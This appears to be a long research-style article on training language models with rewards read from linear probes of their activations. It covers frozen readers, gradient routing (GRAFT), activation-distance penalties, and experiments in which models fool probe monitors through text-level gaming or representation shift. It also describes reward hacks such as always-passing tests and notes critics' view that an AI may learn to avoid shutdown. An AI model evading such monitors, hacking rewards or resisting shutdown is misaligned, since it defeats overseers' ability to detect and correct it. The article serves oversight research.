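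Unlike with an ordinary reward model, the developer trains only a small probe and leaves the network beneath it unchanged. Prasad and colleagues argue that a large, flexible reward model can fit limited labels in many ways, some of which generalize badly, while a small probe on existing features has fewer ways to go wrong. But Yeung and Ramaswamy's linear probe still picked up the style of the answers along with their correctness, even though it was simple.

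The other difference is that the frozen copy starts with the same knowledge and representations as the model being trained, so early in training a reward read from either would be almost the same. A developer can measure how long this lasts by running the same probe on both models' activations at regular checkpoints and recording how often the two scores rank a pair of texts differently. Prasad and colleagues compared the two readings on the finished model and found that they led to equally good choices. If the readings diverged in a longer run, the reward would increasingly reflect the starting model's representation of the text, and the developer would need outside labels to tell which reading was more accurate.

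## Limiting what the reward can change inside the model

A frozen reader can't use anything the trained model learns to represent but doesn't write. A developer who wants to keep the probe on the live model has to limit how much the reward can change the activations the probe reads. The developer can freeze the weights beneath the probe, let the reward update only some weights, or add a penalty that grows as the activations move away from their original values.

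### Freezing the layers beneath the probe

The activation at a given layer depends only on the text and on the weights up to that layer, because earlier tokens affect it only through their activations at lower layers. If the developer freezes every weight up to the probed layer, the same text produces the same activation there throughout training. The activation term E[∇R] is then zero. The developer doesn't need to run a second model, because the model being trained already computes the activation as it writes. Backpropagation can also stop at the frozen layers, which saves computation.

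Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into the first layer's input and to turn the last layer's output into token probabilities. Training that matrix would change the activations at every layer and could undo this protection, so the developer has to freeze it too.

A partly frozen model gives every text the same reward as a frozen reader if the probe reads the same frozen layer in both. Partial freezing therefore doesn't prevent the model from gaming the reward through the text it writes either, and the probe still can't read a concept that only the upper layers have learned. Partial freezing does help with monitoring after training, because every probe at or below the frozen boundary, including the held-out ones, scores a given text exactly as it did before training. Any change in a probe's error rate must therefore come from a change in what the model writes.

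Freezing confines all learning to the layers above the probe, which can leave few to train because developers often place probes high in the network. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the harmfulness probes read layer 19 of models with 32 layers, so freezing would leave about a dozen layers to train. Its honesty probes read layers 20 to 35 of a 40-layer model, which would leave only four or five. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes for invented names, dates and citations and placed these probes 95% of the way up the network, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

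Training only a few upper layers may be enough for some goals. These layers can use anything the lower layers compute, so if the activation already distinguishes false claims from true ones, training could teach the model to retract the false ones. Training only these layers would probably work less well for a skill that needs the frozen layers to compute something new, such as recalling a fact they don't already retrieve.

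The developer could also freeze fewer layers by putting the probe at an earlier one. Wehner and Fritz fitted a probe at every layer and kept the one with the best AUC on validation data, but a developer who plans to freeze the layers beneath the probe might accept a lower AUC to leave more layers trainable.

### Beliefs that learn from prediction, desires that learn from reward

Freezing stops the protected layers from learning anything. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on models of the human brain, describes an arrangement in which they keep learning, but not from the reward, in his February 2026 essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that training an ordinary language model on readings of its internals is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless the reading tools become good enough to detect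 any bad thought, which he considers unlikely.

His counterexample is compassion. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. The brain's reward must therefore respond to something inside the person's learned model of the world, so it is a kind of self-read reward.

Byrnes argues that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. In his simplified picture, beliefs include thoughts and plans, and desires are a learned linear function that scores how good each plan is. The brain updates beliefs using prediction errors and desires using reward. The system that reads beliefs affects the reward, but the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs.

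The same idea can be written with the gradient. Let B be the weights that compute beliefs and D the weights that turn beliefs into choices. The probe's reward is

R(x) = w·h_B(x) + b,

where h_B(x) is the belief activation for text x. D doesn't appear in this formula, so ∇_D R(x) is zero. If the reward updates only D, its gradient contains the writing term and no activation term. Partial freezing is the special case in which B doesn't learn at all.

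When B does learn, the activations change and the probe may become outdated. But the activations change only to improve prediction. In the two-number example, shifting false text by (3, 0) would raise the reward, but there is no general reason it would improve prediction. The developer may still need to refit the probe occasionally, but only to follow changes that the reward didn't directly cause.

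On 13 February, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the reward includes a deception probe, and the system's beliefs already contain two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. Prediction won't create the second plan or push the system toward it. But if the system happens to try that plan, the reward will make it more common. A plan that only partly avoids the probe may also get some reward, and training can then improve it step by step.

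A rare plan can become common as the KL penalty weakens, as the encyclopedia-style text did under a frozen reader. Suppose the system initially chooses an undetected plan once for every 10,000 times it chooses an honest one, and the undetected plan earns one more point of reward. The undetected plan stays rare at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the system chooses it about twice as often as the honest plan. A plan that starts at zero probability would stay there, which is why Byrnes still considers his arrangement much less obviously doomed than training a whole language model on the probe.

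Commenters on the essay questioned the comparison with the brain. One suggested that the brain's readings may simply be robust, because an accurate model of other people is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that this usefulness protects the model but not its link to the reward. Someone can understand that another person is angry without having the usual gut reaction. He thinks such failures are common in people, and he accepts that the approach might not work at all. Another commenter doubted that the brain reads anything as complex as other people's mental states in this way.

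### Routing gradients to chosen weights

A pretrained language model has no obvious boundary between B and D. It learns to predict the next token, and when it generates text, that same prediction determines which token it outputs. The same weights therefore determine both what the model predicts and what it does. Byrnes calls this a huge difference between language models and brains.

One commenter on his essay suggested creating the boundary with *gradient routing*, which controls which weights learn from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient at chosen points in the network by a number m that can differ between examples. If a is the output of some part of the network, the code replaces it with

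m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) is a stop-gradient, which treats a as a constant. The sum always equals a, so the network computes the same result whatever m is. Setting m to 1 lets the part learn from the example as usual, while setting it to 0 prevents it. For Byrnes's arrangement, the developer would block gradients from the probe's reward before they reached the belief weights, but let gradients from prediction through.

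The commenter pointed out that such weights may not exist, and that creating them might make the model less capable. A developer could look for them in a finished model, but Cloud and colleagues think it is very hard to find exactly which part of a network performs a task. They note that a model can quickly relearn a concept that researchers have removed, perhaps because the removal missed some of the relevant weights. Their own method lets a developer choose in advance where the model will store something. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they let gradients for the word "California" reach only one number in the activations at layers 6 to 18. After training, that number was also closely tied to words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted the gradients for those words.

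This spread is called *absorption*. A part of the network that has learned something useful from the routed examples also helps with related, unrouted examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

Cloud and colleagues' reinforcement learning test used a small grid with two goal squares, a diamond that the agent should reach and a ghost that it should avoid. Most episodes were unsupervised, meaning that the reward didn't distinguish between the two squares, and the agent could see whether an episode was supervised. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost in supervised episodes but go to the ghost in unsupervised ones if it was nearby. In the routed version, each supervised episode updated either a diamond module or a ghost module, depending on which square the agent reached. After training, they used only the diamond module. With 5% of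 episodes supervised, this module performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision.

That network was tiny. In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to pretrained language models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its developer didn't intend. Their method, GRAFT, doesn't look for a boundary in the pretrained weights. It freezes them all and adds two sets of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter for wanted behavior and a "forget" adapter for unwanted behavior. Training then repeats these steps:

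1. The model writes texts with both adapters switched on, and each text earns its ordinary reward.
2. A monitor flags some of the texts as reward hacking.
3. Unflagged texts update both adapters. Flagged texts update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient.
4. The model also trains on separate tasks that don't allow hacking, using only the retain adapter.

At the end, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

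The monitor determines which part of the model learns from a text, but it doesn't affect how much reward the text receives. Evading the monitor therefore doesn't increase the reward.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return a solution and the program that tests it, and it earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could hack by returning a test that always passes, removing a rule from the test, or solving an easier problem. The monitor caught every case of the always-passing test and none of the other two hacks.

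| Training | Share of texts with a hack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Ordinary reward, no monitor | most texts |
| Reward penalty on flagged texts | about 26%, by removing a rule |
| Both adapters, no routing, forget adapter deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT | close to zero |

With the penalty, the monitor would have reported no hacks. With GRAFT, the model learned the detectable hack and used it in up to 38% of its texts, but lost it when Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter. The resulting model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the puzzles that made hacking impossible.

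They suggest three reasons why hacks that the monitor misses may stay out of the retain adapter. A model that already earns full reward from a detectable hack gains little from finding another. If the forget adapter makes hacking in general more likely, an undetected hack is less surprising and causes a smaller update. Absorption may also direct more of that update to the forget adapter, but they call their evidence for this weak. The first reason seems to explain the puzzle results, since the undetectable hacks never became common even before the deletion.

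It can't explain their supervised experiment, because the texts there were fixed. They trained Qwen3-32B on coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and labelled a fifth of those hacks. When prompted to hack, the trained model did so on none of 99 test tasks. A model trained only on honest sessions hacked about 30% of the time, and one that used both adapters without routing did so about 80% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, and without the prompt the differences were much less clear.

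GRAFT often improved the wanted skill less than a reward penalty did, perhaps because the model stored some of that skill in the adapter that the developer later deletes. If the model starts writing only hacks, training has no honest attempts to reinforce. Without the extra training on the retain adapter alone, performance on the wanted task fell to nearly zero in two of six toy environments. Ward and colleagues also picked tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so their comparison doesn't show how often a developer would need GRAFT.

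The monitors in the reinforcement learning runs were simple rules applied to the text. A probe could replace them, and the model would then gain no reward by fooling it, either by shifting activations or by choosing misleading text. But this works only if the wanted behavior earns reward from some other source, and Prasad and colleagues had no practical one. Both adapters also change the activations at every layer, so a probe's readings might shift as a side effect, and the developer would have to test the probe again after deleting the forget adapter.

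### Penalizing movement of the activations

A penalty lets every weight learn from the reward but makes changes to the activations costly. For a given text, let d be the difference between the trained model's activation and the original one. If gradients flow through a linear probe, the shift adds w·d to the text's reward. Suppose the developer subtracts L|d|², the squared length of the shift times a penalty weight L. Training then favors the shift that maximizes

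w·d − L|d|².

The gradient with respect to d is w − 2Ld. Setting it to zero gives

d = w/(2L).

The best shift points along the probe's direction and gets shorter as L increases, but it never reaches zero. For a very small shift, the gain is proportional to its length and the penalty to its length squared, so the gain is larger.

In the two-number example, w is (1, 0) and the shift has length 1/(2L). The shift raises the scores of honest and false text by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change, but all the scores are higher relative to the old threshold. In the table, the scores are assumed to have a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is assumed to be 0.5, halfway between the original averages of 2 and −1.

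| Penalty weight L | Shift | Average score of false text | False text that passes as honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 | −1.0 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 16% |
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 31% |
| 1/6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 93% |

The right value of L depends on the scale of the reward. If the developer doubles the reward, the shift becomes w/L, and L has to double to return the shift to its original size.

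If the penalty is M|d|, without the square, the gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the length of the shift d. If M is greater than the length of w, the penalty for any shift exceeds the gain, so the best shift is zero. If M is smaller, the shift grows without limit. This penalty could prevent gaming completely, but it gives no protection if the developer sets M even slightly too low.

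Both penalties also restrict useful learning. Suppose the activation must move in some direction v for the model to behave better. With the squared penalty, the best shift is (w + v)/(2L), so raising L shrinks the useful movement and the gaming by the same factor.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) defines a penalty of this general kind, proportional to the distance between the activations of the original and trained models. The penalty is meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. It counters pressure from the training data rather than from a self-read reward, which pushes directly along w.

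To compute d, the developer also has to run each text through the original model. If all the trainable weights are in small adapters, this requires one more pass with the adapters switched off and almost no extra memory. But the developer could then read the reward from the original activations, which would entirely remove the incentive to shift the trained model's activations. The penalty is therefore most useful when the reward has to reflect something the model learns during training, or when the developer wants a probe to keep working on the live model after deployment. In the second case, the developer could combine the penalty with a frozen reader, so the penalty only has to limit drift that the reward doesn't favor.

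### Which movement to penalize

A penalty on the whole activation is the most restrictive option. The developer can instead penalize only movement along the probe's direction, using the penalty L(w·d)². If w has length 1, the shift along it is still 1/(2L), and the activation can move freely in every other direction. This leaves more room for learning but doesn't protect other probes. In the two-number example, training could lower the second number for false text from 3 to 1 without penalty. The gap between honest and false text on the held-out probe with weights (0.25, −0.97) would then shrink from 2.7 to about 0.75. The developer can add a penalty term for each held-out probe, but those probes would no longer be fully separate from training.

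Plain distance also ignores how much each direction normally varies. A shift of 1 is tiny along a direction in which activations have a standard deviation of 5, and enormous where the standard deviation is 0.1. A statistical distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ of the original activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The penalty becomes L dᵀΣ⁻¹d, and the best shift becomes

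d = Σw/(2L).

This raises the score by wᵀΣw/(2L), where wᵀΣw is the natural variance of the probe's score. If √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) is at most ρ, no linear probe's score can change by more than ρ times its own standard deviation. This includes held-out probes that were left out of the penalty and probes that nobody has trained yet.

A looser version of the penalty compares the two models' activations as whole collections rather than text by text. It can't distinguish a model that games the reward from one that becomes more honest. Suppose the original model writes honest text half the time. Every activation becomes (2, 1) if the model learns to write only honest text, but also if it keeps writing false text and shifts that text's activations by (3, −2). Both results are equally far from the original collection, so they receive the same penalty. Comparing activations for the same text avoids this problem,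 because honest text that keeps its original activation incurs no penalty, however often the model writes it.

Developers can also add the unwanted movement themselves instead of penalizing it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes adding a trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't have to shift along that direction to fit the data. The developer removes the vector afterwards. Ward and colleagues tried this on the arithmetic puzzles with a direction for reward hacking. It reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the model learned less of the wanted skill than with GRAFT. The method is also a poor match for a linear probe reward, because the gain from moving along w is the same wherever the activation starts. Adding a vector in advance therefore doesn't reduce the incentive to move further.

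### Why a penalty on outputs is not enough

The usual KL penalty on output probabilities doesn't keep the activations in place, because a network can compute the same outputs from different activations.

Suppose one layer produces the activation h and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Choose any rotation A. Change the weights that produce the activation so that they give Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The next layer then computes

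WA⁻¹Ah = Wh,

exactly as before. Every output probability is unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero on every possible text. But the old probe now computes w·Ah instead of w·h.

In the two-number example, a quarter turn clockwise moves honest text from (2, 1) to (1, −2) and false text from (−1, 3) to (3, 1). The old probe reads the first number, so it now scores false text 3 and honest text 1, and its AUC falls from 1.0 to 0. A fresh probe that reads the second number with its sign reversed separates the two perfectly. A penalty on changes in the activations would have detected the turn, because honest text moved by 3.2 units and false text by 4.5.

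Because the layers of a real language model add their outputs together, a full rotation requires matching changes in many weight matrices, and training is unlikely to make all of them by accident. Gaming a probe requires much less change, since one layer can add a vector along w and later layers can learn to ignore or subtract it. When gradients flow through the probe, this raises the reward with little or no increase in KL divergence.

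The fixed-probe runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* ended this way despite a KL penalty with a weight of 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama. Using small adapters didn't prevent it either, because a shift along one direction needs very little capacity. But the penalty covered only ordinary requests, so the model could freely change its outputs on harmful ones, and later layers didn't need to cancel the shift there. The runs show that a common form of the penalty fails, but they don't cleanly test the rotation argument.

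Obeso and colleagues provide a cleaner measurement, although they weren't studying gaming. They took a linear probe for invented details and compared two ways of training it. In the first, they trained only the probe and left the language model unchanged. In the second, they also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the model's existing weights, in all the layers below the probe. The loss combined the probe's errors with a penalty for changing the model:

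(1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how far probe accuracy and outputs can come apart.

| | Probe only | Probe and adapters, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on long answers | 0.854 | 0.890 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0 | 0.0046 |

The adapters changed the activations in a way that made the probe clearly more accurate, while the output probabilities barely changed. A judge preferred the modified model's answers to the original's 52.8% of the time, so their quality hadn't suffered. Raising λ brought the outputs even closer to the original model's and lowered the AUC only slightly. The change was beneficial here because training rewarded accurate readings, but training that rewards high scores could also change the activations while barely affecting the outputs.

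Freezing everything beneath the probe also means giving up the better detection that adapters can provide. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported details, the standard adapters, which used a different penalty, raised the share of invented details that the probe caught from 59% to 68%, and from 65% to 72% for Llama-3.3-70B.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested combining the two kinds of training, using the probe to reward the model for avoiding false claims while continuing to train the probe at each step. If the adapters also learned from the probe's errors on labelled texts, a shift that made false text look honest would increase those errors, and training would counteract it. Unlike a distance penalty, this would let the activations move freely as long as the probe still classified them correctly. It could also affect behavior directly, since Obeso and colleagues noticed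 that some lightly regularized adapters made the model more willing to admit uncertainty, although the loss had no term for that.

The protection would depend on the labels. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label their texts. When they planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the model found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probe would learn those mistakes too. As with refitting on stored texts, the labels would also offer little protection against a new style of writing.

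## Whether keeping gradients out of the probe prevents gaming

The defenses so far change the probe, the model it reads or the weights that training can alter. An easier defense changes none of these. The probe scores the live model's activations, and training treats each score as a constant, as standard policy-gradient software does by default, so no gradient flows through the probe. People who study training on model internals disagree about how much protection this gives.

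### The two positions

Supporters of the rule point out that such training contains only the writing term of the gradient. A forum post, *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, describes the pressure on activations as indirect. Training makes the model less likely to write text that sets off the probe, but it doesn't teach the model to produce the same text with different activations. Gaming should then show up in the text, where, according to the post, people should be able to spot it fairly easily. The post doesn't conclude that every such setup is safe. Models have learned to fool monitors that read their chain of thought, even though developers don't backpropagate through those monitors either.

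*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* also argues that training against an accurate probe should change a model's behavior much faster than it teaches the model to fool the probe, if both are equally easy to learn. Suppose the probe flags 16 of 32 sampled texts as reward hacking. Nearly all of the other 16 passed because they contained no hack. Reinforcement learning selects among differences that already exist between samples, and here behavior might account for 99% of the differences in score and probe errors for 1%. The author concedes that this argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe.

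Critics reply that reinforcement learning exists for cases where no useful gradient is available. They argue that removing the gradient slows the model's progress toward a high score without changing the final result. They add that a model's earlier tokens become part of its input, so its activations depend partly on the tokens it generates. Slower training also gives the model more time to try other lies before training removes the ones the probe detects.

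The critics think the training runs behind the encouraging results were too short to be conclusive. Goodfire, for instance, trained Gemma for only about 360 steps. Even if only one text in 10,000 contains a lie that the probe misses, the critics expect that such a lie would come up in a longer run and be reinforced.

### What the writing term does to activations

While the weights stay fixed, a text has only one activation at a given layer and therefore only one score. Supporters of keeping gradients out of the probe are right that a reward on sampled texts can then only favor some texts over others.

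Reinforcement learning leaves out the activation term, so it moves the weights in a different direction than training through the probe does and can stop at different weights. In the two-number example, if separate weights control the share of honest text and the shift d, training on the writing term makes all the text honest and leaves d at zero.

In a real network, however, the same weights produce both the text and the activations. Let W = E[R ∇log p] be the writing term and A = E[∇R] the activation term. A small step of size η along W changes the average score of the texts that the model was already writing by about

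η W·A.

A step along A would change the probe's score on an unchanged text by η|A|², which is never negative, so backpropagating through the probe pushes up such scores at every small step. Without that backpropagation, W·A can be positive, negative or zero. Training doesn't optimize for a positive value, but it does nothing to keep the value at zero.

Once a shift that raises the score of false text has occurred by accident, the reward can start to depend on it. Suppose that one weight makes encyclopedia-style text more likely and also adds to the first number in the activation of any false text. Encyclopedia-style text scores one point more than honest text, so training strengthens the weight. By the time the weight has added 3, plain false text has moved from (−1, 3) to (2, 3) and scores as well as honest text did at the start. A frozen reader would still score plain false text at −1,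 but the reward no longer discourages the model from writing it.

The post on the most forbidden technique recognizes this possibility. When the reward includes a probe's score, training favors any way of writing that happens to produce harmless-looking activations, whereas the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning does not depend on activations. Choosing checkpoints by their live probe score would also favor those whose representations have shifted.

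### Experiments with a probe penalty

*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 forum post from a project that Nanda and Josh Engels advised, reported an encouraging result for the supporters. The project trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grading flaw that let wrong solutions earn full reward. A probe trained on examples of this hack supplied a penalty, and no gradient passed through the probe.

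In three runs of 200 steps, the trained models never hacked on the test problems. During training, each run produced at most 3 hacked answers out of about 51,000. The probe had classified only about 80% of answers correctly. The model learned to hack in one of three other runs, which instead used the true labels with a random 10% reversed.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got a less favorable result in a longer study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which trained the same model for 400 steps with ten random seeds. They trained their main probe on other tasks, which is closer to the position of a developer who doesn't know what hack to expect. The model learned to hack in most runs despite the penalty, and training left the models slightly worse at programming.

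Wong and colleagues then scored the same texts on the activations of both the starting model and the trained model. In every run with the probe penalty, text-level gaming came first, and representation shift appeared only after hacking had become common. On the probe's scale from 0 to 1, the shift lowered the suspicion score by an average of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37). Supporters would expect this order, but the later shift contradicts the stronger claim that keeping gradients out of the probe leaves only text-level gaming.

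The shift can occur even when the probe suppresses hacking. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty. No model learned to hack, and the average shift was zero. They then used the same probe in seven runs with new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. The probe still suppressed hacking, but the shift lowered its scores by 0.32. A developer who checked only the models' behavior would have missed that the probe had become less reliable.

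Run length alone doesn't explain why the earlier study looked better, because the probe trained on the hack itself also suppressed the hack for 400 steps. The probe's training data seem to matter more for behavior. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports the narrower point that a reading from activations can reduce hacking without gradients passing through it. It used internal scores to adjust how strongly each sampled answer affected the update. This substantially reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and restored their coding performance.

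Whether text-level gaming is easier to see depends on the task. In these programming problems, a full set of tests can expose a hack. A false historical claim that scores well on a probe may also fool a person who doesn't look it up. Other forms of gaming are obvious without a checker. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, the task-writing model collapsed onto a single topic under a fixed probe on a frozen reader.

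### How much protection rarity gives

*Steering RL Training* also tests the critics' claim about rare lies. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When it was trained without a penalty, hacks outnumbered correct answers within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked on about 79% of test problems.

The critics are right that a hack's rarity delays it only briefly. If hacking reached about a third of all answers by step 90 and its odds grew at a steady rate, the odds doubled roughly every 10 steps. A hack that started at one in 10,000 would need about three more doublings, or 30 more steps, to reach the same share. Chance could delay it further, because a run with 256 answers per step would at first produce such a hack only about once every 39 steps. Over 400 steps, though, the run would produce it about ten times on average, even if training never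 made it more common.

But a rare hack spreads only if it gets a higher reward than the alternatives. These training methods compare each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. If most of those answers are honest and get full reward, an undetected lie with the same reward gains no advantage.

It also matters whether the probe misses the same kind of hack every time. In the programming task, a correct solution earned 3.0 points and code that ran earned another 0.5. Wong and colleagues estimate that under a monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors, a hack would earn 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt would earn about 1.25. A hack that the monitor always missed would earn the full 3.5.

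That difference explains why, in their experiments, simulated monitors with random errors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, suppressed hacking as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The model can't learn to exploit random errors. The argument from 32 samples therefore applies better to the start of training than to the end. At first, most differences in reward come from real differences in behavior. Once the detectable hacks have disappeared, a hack that the probe reliably misses can keep spreading if it earns more reward than honest work.

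### A student project that used one probe in several ways

In a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy compared several uses of the same kind of probe on a single task, the Countdown number puzzles described earlier. The probe's AUC was 0.982 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.974 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but they trained only the smaller model with a probe.

Using the probe only to pick the answer it scored highest out of 16 finished ones raised accuracy from 55% to 67% in the smaller model and by about 9 points in the larger one. But when the probe was the only reward, it led to the collapse into stock phrases described earlier, and the average score from the equation-checking program fell from 0.57 to 0.32.

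Two other uses caused no such harm:

- **Multiplying the scores.** The reward was the probe's score times the checking program's score. Afterwards, 61.1% of the model's first answers were correct, compared with 58.3% after training on the program's score alone.
- **Choosing which samples to learn from.** The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores contributed to the update. The program still set their rewards. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%.

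Neither gain was statistically significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted one response per problem. The second method roughly halved the number of answers the model offered per response, so the probe still influenced the model's style, though without hurting accuracy.

They argued for another use in theory but did not run it. Policy-gradient training usually subtracts a *baseline*, an estimate of the typical reward, to make the updates less noisy. For text i, their version would use

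rᵢ − b,

where rᵢ is the checking program's score and b is the average probe score of the other texts sampled for the same prompt. Because b doesn't depend on text i, its expected effect on the gradient is b Σ ∇p(x). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and the effect vanishes. Fooling the probe would earn nothing on average. This guarantee would fail if b also depended on the probe's score for text i itself.

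*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) applies a related idea in practice. A linear probe estimates the expected reward from the model's own activations, and the developer keeps refitting the probe during training. For Qwen3-4B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the values they were meant to predict.

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe becomes safer as the model gets less "gradient access" to it. However, none of their runs backpropagated through the probe, so they can't compare training with and without that gradient. Their results do show that severe gaming can occur without it. In the harmless uses of the probe, unlike the failed one, a program that checked the equation still controlled the reward.

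Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether training had changed the effect of the probe's direction inside the model. After the collapse, accuracy was 24% with nothing added to the activations, 25% with the probe's direction added, and 17% with a random direction added. Most of the gap between the two directions therefore came from the random direction lowering accuracy. With only about 100 test cases, that gap is also less than one and a half standard errors. This is weak evidence that the model's representations changed, and they did not fit a fresh probe after training to check.

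### A ranking of setups, and a conjecture against it

In a comment under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, the post's author ranks four setups by how much they improve behavior relative to how much they damage the probe. From least to most favorable, they are:

1. backpropagating through the probe
2. using its score as a reward
3. reading that reward from a frozen copy
4. separating beliefs from desires, as Byrnes proposes, so that the reward doesn't directly update beliefs

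The comment offers no measurements, and its author expects the separation to be quite hard to achieve in language models.

The ranking makes sense for representation shift. Backpropagation directly pushes representations to shift, while a live reward can cause a shift indirectly and then reinforce it. A frozen reader removes that reinforcement, which matters more now that Wong and colleagues have observed such shifts under an ordinary reward. But the ranking is much less informative about text-level gaming, which appeared first in their runs. Freezing the reader doesn't prevent it, and Byrnes accepts in a correction that reward can reinforce an undetected plan under his arrangement too. The ranking also leaves out refitting, which made training through a probe much more effective in the harmfulness experiments.

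One participant in the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suspects that the lowest two places in the ranking should be swapped. Their reasoning is that backpropagating through one probe may only teach the model to evade that probe, while a model that learns to avoid the probe by trial and error may find a change that affects many probes. Nanda replied that he would rather have someone do the research than guess.

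The geometry allows either result. Backpropagation through a linear probe pushes activations along its weight vector, so a second probe at right angles to the first is largely unaffected. An indirect shift can point in any direction, including one that many probes use. A comment in the same thread offers some reassurance by pointing out that reward models are basically linear probes on a network's last layer and that using them doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability. But reward models are usually separate networks, so a language model can't raise their scores by shifting its own activations.

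The closest existing comparison, from the harmfulness experiments of Fel and colleagues, counts against the conjecture. Backpropagating through the reward probe made the original probe much less accurate, while reinforcement learning lowered its AUC only slightly. However, the two experiments used different reward directions and training methods, and because the original probe measured the same concept as the reward, they don't show what happens to probes for other concepts. Wehner and Fritz's experiments don't settle the question either, because the supervised and preference runs used different training texts and they never scored the changing model during the preference runs.

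### The experiment that would decide

A direct test would train three groups of copies of one model on the same task. One group would backpropagate through a fixed probe, another would use the same probe's score only as a reward, and a control group would train without the probe. The first two groups would train on text the current model had just written. A program or outside judge would measure the behavior the probe is meant to detect in all three.

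A fair comparison looks at the two methods after they have improved behavior equally, because one step of backpropagation through the probe can move the activations much further than one step of reinforcement learning. If the rate of bad behavior starts at 40%, researchers could compare the checkpoints at which each method has cut it to 20%. They would then fit fresh probes to each model and test held-out probes for the same concept and for others.

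| Finding at equal behavioral gain | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Old probes fail after backpropagation but mostly survive reward training | Keeping gradients out protects the activations |
| Old probes fail about equally under both methods, but later under reward training | Reinforcement learning reaches the same end more slowly |
| Backpropagation damages mainly the training probe, while reward training damages many others | Reward training does broader damage |

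Training fresh probes would show whether the information is still readable in each case. Adding a group whose reward comes from a frozen reader would show how much of the damage depends on reading the live model.

One run per method would not be enough. In Wong and colleagues' ten-seed experiment, the confidence interval for the average shift was about ±0.12. With similar variation, ten runs per method could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.2 or more. The runs would also have to continue well past the first improvement in behavior, because the representation shift in that experiment appeared only after hacking had become established.

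## Whether gaming is easier than the wanted behavior, and for how long

A probe that a model could learn to fool may still work as a reward if the model learns the wanted behavior first. Much of the case for training on internals depends on the wanted behavior being easier to learn than fooling the probe. Supporters and critics disagree about how often this is true, and whether it stays true as tasks get harder and training runs get longer.

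### The easiest-route argument

Nanda argues that any term a developer adds to training creates pressure to find a way to break it, but that gradient descent generally takes the easiest route. If breaking the probe is the only way to do well on the task, the probe has to be very robust. If the model can also do well by behaving as the developer wants, the probe only has to be harder to break than that behavior is to learn, which is a much weaker requirement. He thinks this has worked to some extent in concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method that deletes chosen directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning. Goodfire calls the principle "not fighting backprop", and Prasad and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their 360-step hallucination run.

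A small experiment in *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* fits this view. A model learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions under a reward it could cheat, and its cheating was often low-effort and obvious. It almost never produced cleverer, hidden kinds of cheating, so training had little chance to reward them.

Critics reply that whether gaming is easier than the wanted behavior depends on how well a model can disguise a concept without damaging its computation, and on how strongly the reward favors the unwanted behavior. For example, an AI system may learn to avoid being shut down because staying on helps with almost any goal. Critics doubt that training with a linear probe could remove this behavior, because so much of the reward would still favor it. They expect better results when the unwanted behavior is an inessential shortcut and training steers the model away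 from it early.

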